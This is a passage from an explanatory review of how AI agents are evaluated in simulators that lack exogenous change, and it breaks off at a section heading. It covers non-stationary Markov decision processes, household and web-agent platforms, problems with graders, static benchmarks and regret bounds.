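# Evaluating agents in simulators that lack unexpected environmental change

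## What it means for an environment to change on its own

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions, such as a robot in a kitchen, a driving program on a road, or a language model that books flights through a website. Researchers train and test many agents in simulators, which are programs that imitate the kitchen, road or website, because mistakes there do little harm and a test can run thousands of times. Most of these simulators change only when the agent acts, whereas real kitchens, roads and websites also change on their own.

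An *exogenous change* is a change in the environment that the agent's own actions did not cause. For example, someone might move a cup while a household robot is crossing the room to fetch it, causing the robot to miss when it tries to grasp the cup. This failure cannot occur in a *static simulator*, whose state changes only when the agent acts, because the cup stays in place however long the robot takes. A *dynamic simulator* allows exogenous changes during a run.

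### The Markov decision process

Much of the research on this subject comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. An *episode* is one run of a task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit.

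The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, writes as

M = ⟨S, A, P, R⟩.

S is the set of states (where the robot is, where the cup is, what the gripper holds), A is the set of actions, and R gives the reward. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. If the robot's grip holds nine times in ten, P(cup in gripper | cup within reach, grasp) is 0.9.

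The model rests on two assumptions. The first, the Markov assumption, is that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. The second is that P and R stay the same over time, which makes the environment *stationary*. Padakandla lists stationarity among the conditions under which the standard learning algorithms provably converge on the best achievable reward. Outcomes in a stationary environment can still be random, as long as their probabilities stay fixed. In a *non-stationary* environment, P or R changes over time.

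A planning model can include changes that the agent doesn't cause. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) describe an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a lab. Mail arrives, the user asks for coffee and the lab gets messier, whatever the robot does. They call these exogenous events, which cause transitions much as actions do but are outside the decision maker's control. In their example, mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, wherever the robot is, and they include that probability in the transition probabilities of every action. "Move counterclockwise" then covers both the robot's move and the possible arrival of mail.

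The same arithmetic works for the cup. Suppose someone takes it with probability 0.2 before the robot gets there, and the grip holds with probability 0.9 if the cup is still in place. The fetch then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is a fixed number in an ordinary, stationary MDP.

Folding outside events into the effects of the agent's actions hides a choice about order that the designer of a static simulator never has to make. If the person and the robot reach for the cup in the same time step, the simulator needs a rule for who gets it. Boutilier and colleagues raise the same problem for mail that arrives during a pickup, where the result depends on which came first. Sometimes no ordering gives the right answer. For example, lifting one side of a table spills the glass on it, but lifting both sides at once does not.

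### Chance, motion and new rules

People say "changing environment" about three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

Random outcomes under fixed rules do not by themselves make a simulator dynamic. A static simulator can make a wheel slip on one move in ten, but nothing happens until the agent acts.

Another kind of change is a state that evolves by itself under fixed rules. A fire spreads from the sofa to the curtains whether or not the robot does anything, but the rules for how it spreads stay the same. In *ExoPredicator*, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use the example of a kettle that keeps heating while the robot chops vegetables, which a good plan takes advantage of. They point out that PDDL, for decades the standard language for writing planning problems, describes only the effects of the agent's own actions and treats each action as instantaneous.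 So the assumption that the world changes only when the agent acts is built into planning software as well as simulators.

The remaining case is a change in the rules. For example, a door that used to open inward might now open outward, so the same push has a different result. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit of small non-stationary test worlds, illustrates this with Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent crosses ice and moves in its intended direction only with some probability. Slipping is ordinary chance while that probability stays constant, but the environment is non-stationary if the ice gets slicker and the probability drops.

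*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between motion and new rules. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule look different at every step, but this isn't a shift because the process that generates the steps stays the same. A shift occurs if the experimenter replaces that rule with random moves or moves of two cells. By this standard, a simulator can be both dynamic and stationary, as with the cup, the kettle and the fire. It can also be non-stationary while nothing in it visibly moves, as with the door.

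"Exogenous" also has more than one meaning. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formally defines *exogenous Markov decision processes*, which split the state into an exogenous part and an endogenous part. Both parts affect what happens, but the agent's actions influence only the endogenous part. By that definition, the person in the kitchen is exogenous. The cup's position is endogenous because the robot can move the cup too, even though it did not cause this particular move. Liang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any process that runs without the agent's continued intervention, including a kettle that the robot itself switched on.

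Some exogenous changes don't affect what the agent should do. *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes* (2019) describes a result by Dietterich and colleagues for the case where the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the endogenous state and another that depends on the exogenous state. In that case, a policy that is optimal for the endogenous problem is also optimal for the whole problem. For example, rain on the window may lower the reward by the same amount whatever the agent does, but it doesn't change the best way to fetch a cup. A simulator therefore loses little by leaving out the rain, but it loses a lot by leaving out the person, whose actions can change what the agent should do.

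### Why a hidden cause looks like a new rule

Suppose the person in the 0.72 example is sometimes at home and sometimes out. The fetch succeeds 72% of the time when someone is home and 90% of the time when nobody is. A robot that can tell whether anyone is home faces one fixed set of rules, with "person home" as part of the state. For a robot that can't tell, the success rate stays at 90% for a while, drops to 72%, and later recovers, with nothing in its observations to mark the switch. To that robot, this looks like a change in the rules, as if someone had loosened its gripper.

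Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe two views of a changing environment. In one, the transition and reward functions depend on time. In the other, the world runs on fixed rules and only seems to change because the agent cannot see some of the causes. They also show that a problem in either form can be translated into the other. For example, an environment with time-dependent transitions P(s′ | s, a, t) can be given a larger state ŝ = (s, t). The transitions P(ŝ′ | ŝ, a) no longer change, so the environment is stationary, but the agent observes only s. This is a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent gets observations instead of the full state.

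The translation doesn't make anything easier to learn. Khetarpal and colleagues concede that an arbitrarily changing environment stays unwieldy in this form, since the right action may depend on the entire history. Structure in the hidden part helps. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes hidden-mode MDPs, which assume a small number of modes, each a stationary environment, with one active at a time. The agent cannot see which mode is active and has to estimate it from past observations. The kitchen with the unseen person has two modes, "home" and "out".

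Whether an environment counts as stationary depends partly on how much the modeller put into the state. Boutilier and colleagues explain in a footnote that calling a model stationary means its state carries enough detail that the time doesn't matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the state leaves out something needed for prediction, the agent is solving a different problem from the one its designers had in mind.

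Chance adds to the difficulty. The robot has about a 7% chance of failing at least three times in ten tries when nobody is home, and about a 56% chance when someone is. Three failures in ten tries are therefore evidence that someone is home, but not proof. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025), a review of how people learn, gives an everyday example. A croissant from the usual bakery tastes a little different each time, and a new pastry chef can change how the croissants taste on average. One bad croissant could mean a bad day or a new chef. The customer should keep trusting long experience if it was a bad day, but mostly discard it if there is a new chef.

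### Questions that describe a change

Since so many situations share the label, a claim that an agent "handles change" needs some detail before anyone can check it. Keplinger and colleagues organise the field around four questions:

- "What changes?" In NS-Gym this is a parameter such as gravity or the slipperiness of the ice. Wibowo and colleagues list five places where a change can enter: the starting state, the way states turn into observations, the way hardware carries out the policy, the transitions, and the reward. A rehung door alters transitions, a greasy camera lens alters observations, and an owner who now wants tea alters the reward.
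- "How does it change?" It may happen once, drift gradually, or come and go. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, match these patterns to different demands on memory. After an abrupt change the agent should drop old evidence quickly. Under slow drift it should weight recent evidence more. If old conditions return, it needs to have kept what it learned about them.
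- "Can the agent detect the change?" A robot may get a message from a separate monitoring program, or may have only its own failures to go on.
- "Can the agent know the updated parameter that has changed?" A warning that the ice is slicker does not tell the agent how slick. In NS-Gym the experimenter can send a bare flag that something changed, a flag plus the size of the change, or an up-to-date model of the environment, though never a forecast of later changes. Even full knowledge may fall short, because the agent may have no time to train a new policy.

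An environment can change between episodes or within one. If the cup starts in a different place each morning and then stays there, the change happens between episodes, and the robot only needs to look once, at the start. If the cup moves while the robot is on its way, the change happens within the episode, and the robot has to look again. Many simulators vary the starting layout, lighting or physics between episodes, a technique called domain randomization, but nothing then changes on its own during the episode. Run and Ding argue that success under such variation shows that an agent can cope with new fixed tasks, but not how it handles a task that changes halfway through. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), research on rule changes also largely studies transitions and rewards that change between episodes.

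Changes also differ in how visible they are to the agent. An *announced* change comes with an explicit signal, such as the message "I've put the cup in the sink." A *partly visible* change leaves traces that become clear only over several observations, such as footsteps and then an empty patch of table. A *silent* change comes with no notice, so the agent must discover it by observing. These kinds of change test different abilities. As Run and Ding note, an agent that succeeds when a clean message announces every change has mostly shown that it can use messages.

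Some changes to an environment are hard to detect from what the agent observes. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case with two positions, left and right. At first, 70% of runs begin on the left, and the agent's camera reports the position correctly. Later, only 30% begin on the left, but the camera now flips the image, swapping left and right. The agent still sees "left" at the start of 70% of runs, so its initial observations don't reveal the change. It can detect the change only by moving and seeing the image move the wrong way. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) treats a harder version, in which a component changes but everything the agent experiences under its current policy stays the same. For example, a robot that always uses the left-hand door will never find out that the right-hand one is locked. The remedy in that case is deliberate probing, in which the agent takes actions to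 test whether things still work.

Khetarpal and colleagues make another distinction that matters for experiments, between *passive* change, which doesn't depend on what the agent does, and *active* change, which does. A person who takes the cup because they are thirsty is a source of passive change. If they take it because the robot keeps knocking into the table, the change is active, and the robot's policy helps determine how much change it encounters.

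### What "unexpected" means

Here, a change is unexpected if it is absent from the agent's model of the environment or from its training, whether or not the change is random. A robot trained in a kitchen where people take the cup one time in five cannot predict when the cup will disappear, but it has learned to deal with disappearances. For a robot trained in a static simulator, the cup's disappearance is unexpected even if the owner clears it away at eight o'clock every morning.

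*How uncertain are you?* (Pajkossy, Gesztesi and Racsmány, 2023) draws a related distinction in psychology between *expected uncertainty*, where an outcome follows only with a certain probability, and *unexpected uncertainty*, where a sudden change in the environment makes the expectations themselves invalid. This definition ties the unexpected to a change in the world. A simulator-trained agent, however, may be surprised by a world that is running as it always has, because its training left something out.

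Molineaux and Aha (2014) turned this idea into a procedure in *Learning Unknown Event Models*. Their agent, FoolMeTwice, predicts what it should observe after each action and compares that with what it does observe. When the two differ, it searches for a history that would explain the difference, using the events already in its model. The search assigns a penalty of 1 for adding a known event to the history and 10 for assuming an effect that no known event explains, so the agent considers an unknown event only when known events can't explain what it observed. It then works out the conditions under which the new event seems to occur and adds the event to its model. In simulated navigation tasks, the version that learned new events had a significantly lower execution cost than versions that did not.

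In the cup example, the difference lies entirely in the robot's model. If the model includes people who move things, the robot can easily explain an empty table, and the sensible next step is to check the counter. If it doesn't, the robot may attribute the empty table to a broken sensor or a failed grasp, or have no explanation for it at all. The distinction is somewhat less clear for agents built on language models, because their training text includes many descriptions of people moving cups. Only experiments can show whether these agents act on that knowledge during a task.

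## What common simulators keep fixed, and why

Most simulated robots are the only agents in their environments. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander et al., 2023) calls them "hermits" and points out that even simulators where they can open drawers and carry mugs assume that the one agent causes every change. *HAZARD Challenge* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2024) makes the same criticism of the tasks researchers have built on six well-known platforms: AI2-THOR, Habitat, iGibson, VirtualHome, SAPIEN and ThreeDWorld.

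Both groups were presenting new software to fill the gap, so they had a reason to stress it. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021) had no such reason when they compared nine simulators for embodied agents (agents with a real or simulated body) in *A Survey of Embodied AI*. None of the seven features they compared covers whether anything happens while the agent does nothing. The closest is support for more than one agent, which they found in three of the nine simulators.

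The complaint is fair for most tasks, but the platforms differ, and several have changed since.

### Household simulators

AI2-THOR, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers furnished rooms where an agent can open, slice and cook things. According to its documentation, a program sends an action, and the simulator carries it out and returns a description of the room. If the action fails, the room stays as it was. Food that leaves the stove or the fridge does return to room temperature by itself, by default after ten seconds, but commands can lengthen that time or switch the process off. Other changes mostly start with the agent. The updated version of *AI2-THOR* (2017) gives the examples of a coffee machine that fills a mug once the agent turns it on, and a table whose contents fall and break when the agent pushes it. Several agents can share a room, and each agent's actions are then exogenous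 changes for the others.

Meta's Habitat has moved furthest from a static world. The first version, introduced in *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), used scans of real buildings that an agent could travel through, but the agent could not move anything. *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) added loose objects and working drawers and fridges. Its simulator, described as "lazy", saves computation by not recomputing the physics of distant objects. It also assumes that only the robot and gravity can exert force, so nobody can shut the kitchen fridge while the robot is in the living room.

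Habitat 3.0 adds humanoids that can change the environment while a robot is working. They walk around and pick up or put down objects, and a person can control one with a keyboard or a virtual-reality headset. The humanoids are simple (their walk is one recorded stride on a loop), but they can, for example, take a cup that the robot is on its way to fetch.

iGibson 2.0, from Stanford, adds physical processes. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *iGibson 2.0*, gave objects a temperature, a wetness level, dust and stains. A fish near a lit stove warms at every step, cooks and eventually burns. When the stove is off the fish cools again, though it still looks burnt. Dust and stains work differently, because they can appear only at the start of an episode, so a table that the robot has wiped stays clean. Zhou and colleagues count iGibson 2.0 as a partial exception, since a few quantities such as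 heat pass between objects. There are also people in it for one navigation task, but Puig and colleagues note that they are rigid bodies moving on fixed tracks. The documentation page for BEHAVIOR's *temperature* feature, in a later Stanford simulator, describes a similar process in which objects drift towards the surrounding temperature at each step and burning objects stay at the temperature of the fire.

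In VirtualHome, simulated people act out written programs such as "walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit". Before the animation begins, the simulator adds any object that the program mentions and the home lacks, then searches for a way to carry out every step (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018). Planning the whole run in advance is safe only if nothing will interfere with the plan.

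SAPIEN specialises in objects with moving parts, such as cabinets and taps. Duan and colleagues count 2,346 such objects and list no support for a second agent. A drawer slides realistically, but only when the robot pulls it.

ThreeDWorld (Gan, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), built at MIT and partner institutions, simulates cloth and liquids as well as solid objects. It has no scripted animation, so an object moves only when a force acts on it. That force can come from something other than the agent under test, since a researcher's program can push an object directly, and other agents or a person in virtual reality can share the scene. Zhou and colleagues added fire, flood and wind to the platform. So if a ThreeDWorld task is static, it is because its designers made it that way.

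### Software environments

*DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same assumption in environments where language models use software tools. Examples include WebArena, which consists of working websites, OSWorld, which consists of working desktop computers, and AppWorld, which has everyday apps and graders that inspect the state the agent leaves them in. In most such environments, the paper reports, little changes after the task begins except through the agent's own actions. If the agent sees an available hotel room, the room is still available ten steps later, whereas on a real booking site another guest may have taken it.

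Two related environments include a user as well as an agent. In tau-bench, the user is a simulated customer whom the agent serves under a company's policies, and the customer's messages bring in information from outside. In its successor, tau2-bench, the user can also change the shared environment. By the definition used here, a change the user makes unprompted is exogenous, while one the user makes on the agent's instructions is closer to the agent's own action.

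AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, varies the details of each task between runs. Yang and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily bring any outside change during a run.

### Four ways of holding still

The word "static" covers at least four separate design choices, and a platform can drop one while keeping the rest.

Simulated time can stop while an agent chooses its next action. Each step in Habitat 2.0 simulates one thirtieth of a second, whether the robot's policy took a millisecond or an hour to choose the action. (The robot acts on an image that is one step old so that the simulator can compute physics and images at the same time, but this delay is the same for every agent.) iGibson 2.0 also advances by steps, so cooking fish burns if the robot takes too many steps, regardless of how long it thinks between them. A slow planner is therefore not penalized for its thinking time.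 In Gaia2, a test of software agents, the environment instead runs independently of the agent.

A simulator may also have nothing besides the agent that moves objects or changes data. The free hotel room and the cup on a table in Habitat 2.0 are examples. A running clock alone would not change either one, because nobody else is there to book the room or take the cup.

A third choice is to start every episode from a clean reset. A Habitat episode specifies a building, a starting position and a goal, and AI2-THOR has a command that puts every object back exactly where it was in an earlier run. If a robot leaves a mug on the floor in one episode, the mug won't be there in the next. The agent never has to deal with the effects of its actions in earlier episodes, or with changes that happened while it was away.

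Finally, the rules and tools can stay the same. In iGibson 2.0, each type of heat source warms food at a set rate, and stoves never malfunction. In the first Habitat experiments, a turn command always rotated the agent by exactly ten degrees. A software example is a booking tool that accepts the same inputs on every call, though real services rename fields and withdraw functions. Yang and colleagues mention two 2026 projects, ProEvolve and EvoArena, that vary tools and data formats, but only between successive versions or tasks.

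The table gives each platform's usual arrangement.

| Platform | Clock | What else can cause change | Start of an episode | Rules and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2-THOR | Advances action by action | Heat loss; other agents, if added | Reset, with exact positions if wanted | Fixed, unless a researcher alters (say) an object's mass |
| Habitat 2.0 | Advances step by step | Gravity only | Set building, position and goal | Fixed |
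| Habitat 3.0 | Advances step by step | Simulated people, or real people controlling them | Set in advance | Fixed |
| iGibson 2.0 | Advances step by step | Heat, water, people on tracks | Generated from a description; dust appears only now | Fixed |
| VirtualHome (2018) | Plays a program planned in advance | Nothing beyond the characters | Missing objects added first | Fixed set of actions |
| SAPIEN | Advances step by step | Nothing in the usual tasks | Built by the researcher | Fixed |
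| ThreeDWorld | Advances with each batch of commands | Other agents, people in virtual reality or direct forces, if added | Built by the researcher | Fixed, unless a researcher alters mass or friction |
| WebArena, OSWorld, AppWorld | Waiting makes little difference | Little or nothing | Same prepared state for each run | Fixed |
| tau-bench | Advances with the conversation | The user's messages | Same prepared state for each run | Fixed |
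| tau2-bench | Advances with the conversation | The user's messages and actions | Same prepared state for each run | Fixed |

The third column varies most across platforms. Designers have added people, heat and other agents, but in nearly every row the agent still has unlimited time to think, a fresh start and tools that never change. A platform can therefore be dynamic in one respect and static in the other three.

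### Why designers choose stillness

Savva and colleagues give five reasons to train robots in simulation: the real world is slow, dangerous, resource-intensive, hard to control and hard to reproduce. The need for speed, control and reproducibility also favours a static environment. The danger of real-world training doesn't justify leaving people out of a simulator, since a robot can't hurt a simulated person.

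Reproducibility matters because researchers want to give two agents the same problem and to rerun any result that looks odd. iGibson 2.0 records every state and can replay a run exactly. Outside change makes runs harder, but not impossible, to reproduce. Yang and colleagues fix the random seed (the number from which a program generates its "chance" events) before each run. Even so, two robots can face different tests under the same script. If a simulated person always takes the cup at step 40, a robot that reaches the cup by step 30 never encounters the change, while one that arrives after step 40 does.

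Speed was the main motive for Habitat 2.0. Szot and colleagues report about 1,200 steps per second for one robot and 26,000 on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with 10 to 400 typically for other simulators. They estimate that this cuts six months of experiments to under two days. Faster simulation also makes longer training practical, which can change a study's conclusions. Savva and colleagues trained navigation agents for 75 million steps, compared with 5 million in an earlier study, and found that learned agents beat hand-engineered ones, reversing the earlier result. Generating 75 million frames takes almost nine days at 100 frames per second, but about two hours at 10,000, a rate Habitat could exceed.

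The speed argument has limits. Updating the neural network during training also takes time, so a faster simulator helps less. *AI2-THOR* reports average training speeds of about 168 frames per second on its own platform and 231 on the first Habitat, a far smaller gap than in their raw rendering speeds. Adding a person is also practical. In Habitat 3.0, a lone robot runs at 245 frames per second, two robots at 150, and a robot with a humanoid at 136, so most of the slowdown comes from adding a second agent of any kind.

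The last reason is that failures are easy to explain when only the agent can change the environment. If the cup was there at the start and nobody else could touch it, an empty gripper means that the robot made a mistake. With a person in the kitchen, the robot may have made a mistake, the person may have taken the cup at a moment that left no way to succeed, or the simulator's designer may have scheduled an event that could never sensibly happen. Keeping good records helps separate these explanations. Yang and colleagues log outside events separately from the agent's changes, so they can check whether an event worked properly without looking at how the agent responded.

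### How change breaks a grader

Automatic grading is probably the strongest practical reason to keep the environment fixed. In a static task, the designer can decide in advance what counts as success and write a program to check for it, but that program may give the wrong result if something other than the agent changes the environment.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that has to book a meeting for 15:30. While the agent is working, the user moves the meeting to 16:00. The original grader still checks for 15:30, so it rejects the correct booking and would accept the outdated one. The grader has to check for 16:00 instead and keep all its other checks, such as who is invited. Deleting the time check would let the grader accept a booking at the wrong time, such as 09:00.

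But not every event should change the grader. If the room becomes unavailable, the user still wants to meet at 15:30, so an agent that moves the meeting to a time when the room is free has failed. For each event, the designer has to work out whether it changed what the user wants or only how the agent can achieve it. Doing this by hand for thousands of tasks takes a lot of work, so Yang and colleagues have a language model revise the affected checks.

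Household tasks have the same weakness. Habitat 2.0 counts a tidying task as a success if every target object is within 15 centimetres of its assigned place. If a simulated child picked up a mug after the robot had put it away correctly, the robot would fail despite its good work. If the child happened to put the mug in the right place instead, the robot would get credit for doing nothing. Navigation scores can go wrong too. A Habitat episode may include a precomputed shortest path to the goal, which is no longer a fair standard once somebody has closed a door along it.

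### The case for static tests

Some researchers want evaluation to be even more static. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced StaticEmbodiedBench in *Static and Plugged*, replacing the simulator with still images. They argue that success in most tasks depends on a few key moments, such as identifying the right object or grasping it in the right place, and that the route between them seldom matters. If so, a test can show the model only those moments.

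The benchmark has two parts. In one, models that take in images and text answer 1,000 questions about planning, perception and what to do next. In the other, models that control robots receive the opening image of each of 100 tabletop tasks and predict the arm's movements. The score depends on how far the predicted movements are from those recorded when a human expert steered a real arm through the same task. An error of a millimetre or less gets full marks, and an error of a metre or more gets none.

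Xiao and colleagues put the time per test item at about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds in a simulator or on a real robot. Setup takes minutes, rather than hours or days for a simulator or days or weeks for a robot. A laboratory can compare thirty models in an afternoon.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the static score predicts real performance by running one model, Octo, on 50 of the tasks with a real arm. The correlation between static score and real success was 0.63 for position, 0.62 for rotation and 0.73 for the gripper, an average of 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that the static score accounts for roughly 40 to 50 percent of the variation in real success, which is useful for a test that takes very few resources to run. But because the comparison covers only one model, it doesn't show that the benchmark would rank different models correctly. They did not measure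 the gap for the question-answering part, though they expect it to be negligible in many cases, and they limit their claims to tabletop work.

Xiao and colleagues also use "dynamic" in a different sense, to mean that the arm physically carries out the task. They don't mention anyone moving the objects while it does so. The correlation therefore supports using still images as a stand-in for a real arm in a still scene, but provides no evidence about a scene that changes. The best model scored 89 on planning a whole task but only 53 on choosing the next step partway through. Xiao and colleagues take the low score as a sign that models struggle to adapt to changes in the environment. But the questions showed ordinary images from the middle of a task, in which nothing unexpected had happened, so the low score may reflect trouble working out how much of the task is done.

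The more general defence of static tests is that they isolate one ability. If a robot can't grasp a cup that stays still, its designers need to fix that before they worry about people moving cups. They couldn't tell from a poor score in a busy kitchen whether the robot had grasped badly or had failed to notice that the cup was gone. A static test measures the grasp alone, and its score provides the baseline needed to measure the effect of change.

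This defence applies to abilities that work the same way whether or not the environment changes, such as recognising a cup or closing a gripper. It doesn't apply to noticing that the cup has moved, doubting an old observation or dropping a plan that no longer works, because a static test never requires these. Xiao and colleagues regard most of what happens between key moments as redundant. That holds as long as nothing in the environment changes between those moments, but someone could take the cup in that time.

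## Theory: what a learner can guarantee when the rules change

Even without a dynamic simulator, researchers can use learning theory to calculate how much an agent gains by doubting old observations. They work out how much reward it loses if the rules change and it keeps acting on those observations.

### Two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two corridors. Corridor A gets it to its destination 90% of the time for the first 1,000 tries. Then people start storing boxes there, and the success rate drops to 10%. Nobody tells the robot about the change, but it already knows that corridor B works 50% of the time.

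One robot judges corridor A by its average over every try so far. After n tries among the boxes, it has had about 900 + 0.1n successes in 1,000 + n tries, and it switches to B when the average falls below one half:

(900 + 0.1n) / (1,000 + n) < 0.5, which requires n > 1,000.

So it needs about 1,000 more tries to switch. Each try yields on average 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 fewer successes than a try in corridor B would, for a total loss of about 400 successes.

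Another robot averages only its last 100 tries. That average falls below one half once more than 50 of those tries come after the change, so the robot switches after about 50 tries and loses about 20 successes.

If the boxes never arrive, both robots choose corridor A every time and succeed on about 90% of tries. A static test can't distinguish them, however long it runs, even though one loses twenty times as much as the other when the corridor changes.

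### Measuring the change and the loss

A non-stationary MDP gives the transition probabilities and rewards a time index:

Mₜ = ⟨S, A, Pₜ, Rₜ⟩, for t = 1, …, T.

The states and actions stay the same, and T is the length of the run. The *variation budget* is the total amount of change over the run. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use one budget for rewards and another for transitions:

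Bᵣ = Σₜ max |Rₜ₊₁(s, a) − Rₜ(s, a)|

Bₚ = Σₜ max Σₛ′ |Pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) − Pₜ(s′ | s, a)|

At each step, the maximum is the change at the state and action where the rules changed most. If a successful trip earns a reward of 1, the boxes in corridor A use 0.8 of the reward budget only once. When the robot's chance of fetching a cup drops from 0.9 to 0.72 because an unseen person has come home, the drop uses 0.36 of the transition budget, since success becomes 0.18 less likely and failure 0.18 more likely. A kettle that heats under fixed rules uses none of either budget.

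The budget is a crude measure of difficulty. Rehanging one door uses as much of it as rehanging every door in the building at once, and a change in a corridor that no good route passes through still counts in full.

*Dynamic regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a policy that is best at every moment:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ (ρ*ₜ − expected reward at step t),

where ρ*ₜ is the best long-run average reward available if the rules of step t lasted for ever. For tasks that come in episodes, *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the agent's expected total in each episode with that of the best policy for the episode.

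The older measure, *static regret*, compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) calls it inappropriate when the best policy can change, as it does in the corridor example. Over 2,000 tries, always taking A yields 900 + 100 = 1,000 successes, and so does always taking B. The robot with the lifetime average also gets about 1,000, so its static regret is about zero. But taking A before the change and B after it would have yielded 900 + 500 = 1,400, so its dynamic regret is about 400.

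### How much loss is unavoidable

Theorists usually count a method as successful if its regret grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per step then shrinks towards zero. They often start with the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with a single state and K actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. If nothing changes, good methods keep regret on the order of √T.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out the effect of a variation budget V. The lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee is then of the order of

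(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to a factor that is logarithmic in the number of arms. For a million tries, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Constants aside, even a small fixed budget makes the guaranteed loss about ten times as large.

The proof that no method can do better divides the run into batches of b tries. In each batch, one arm chosen at random is better than the others by about 1/√b. That margin is too small for any agent to identify the arm reliably before the batch ends, so the agent loses about b × 1/√b = √b per batch. What it learns doesn't help in the next batch, because the better arm is chosen at random again. Over T/b batches, the total loss is about T/√b. Shorter batches therefore increase the loss, but they also use more of the budget V, because T/b changes of size 1/√b add up to T/b^(3/2). Setting this sum equal to V gives b = (T/V)^(2/3) and a total loss of about V^(1/3)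 · T^(2/3).

For the same reason, no method succeeds when change grows in proportion to time. If V = cT, the batch length is c^(−2/3), which doesn't depend on T. With c = 0.001, a batch lasts 100 tries and the good arm is better by about 0.1. The agent loses on the order of 0.1 per try, and a longer run doesn't help, because the agent never gets more than 100 tries to learn about present conditions. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, point out that under gradual, continuous change an agent's average loss can shrink to zero only if the environment settles down.

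This result still allows some agents to do better than others under steady change. It also applies only to the worst sequence of changes, and its proof depends on changes that past experience doesn't help to predict. An owner who clears the table at eight every morning also uses up budget in proportion to time, but an agent with a clock can learn the schedule.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated a two-armed bandit whose success rates rose and fell in opposite waves. With a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew as √T, regret grew as T^0.92, somewhat faster than the predicted T^0.83. When the budget grew as T^0.9, regret grew in proportion to T.

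*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) studies agents that only have to meet a set standard, such as 80% success. In a stationary bandit where some arm meets the standard, an agent can keep its total shortfall below a constant, however long it runs. A single change in the environment makes that impossible in general. With L stationary stretches (L ≥ 2), the best achievable shortfall over T rounds grows as L log T.

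### Forgetting and restarting

The simplest remedy is to forget old observations, as the robot with the 100-try window does. An agent can also give old observations gradually less weight, or erase everything at regular intervals. Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that versions of all three methods achieve the best possible order of regret for bandits.

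Forgetting old observations makes an estimate noisier, because fewer remain to average. Suppose corridor A always succeeds 60% of the time. A robot's average over its last 100 tries will fall below 50% about 2% of the time, but its average over the last ten will do so about 17% of the time. Such a dip would send the robot to the worse corridor, where it collects no new evidence about A. But a ten-try window would also get it away from the boxes after about 5 tries instead of 50.

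The right compromise depends on how much change to expect. The restarting method of Besbes and colleagues erases its memory every (K log K)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3) tries. With two corridors (K), 2,000 tries (T) and a budget of 0.8 (V), it restarts about every 205 tries, even though the corridors change only once.

In an MDP the agent has to estimate where actions lead as well as what they earn. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards*, applied windows to this case. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, describes a recent version:

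1. Keep only the data from the most recent W episodes.
2. Estimate rewards and transitions from those data.
3. Add a bonus to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.
4. Plan as if the estimates plus bonuses were true.
5. Carry out the plan for one episode, then move the window forward.

Cheung and colleagues found a flaw in simply adding a window to a standard algorithm of this kind. Observations from different times can combine into a model that matches none of the environments the agent has been in. In that model, getting from one state to another may seem to take about as many steps as the window is long, even if the real journey is always short. Their remedy is to be more optimistic still, by letting the planner consider transition probabilities slightly outside the range that the recent data support. With that change, they proved a regret bound of the order of

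D · (Bᵣ + Bₚ)^(1/4) · S^(2/3) · A^(1/2) · T^(3/4),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D is the *diameter*, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best route. A second algorithm adjusts the window as it goes and reaches the same order without knowing the budgets.

### Testing for a change

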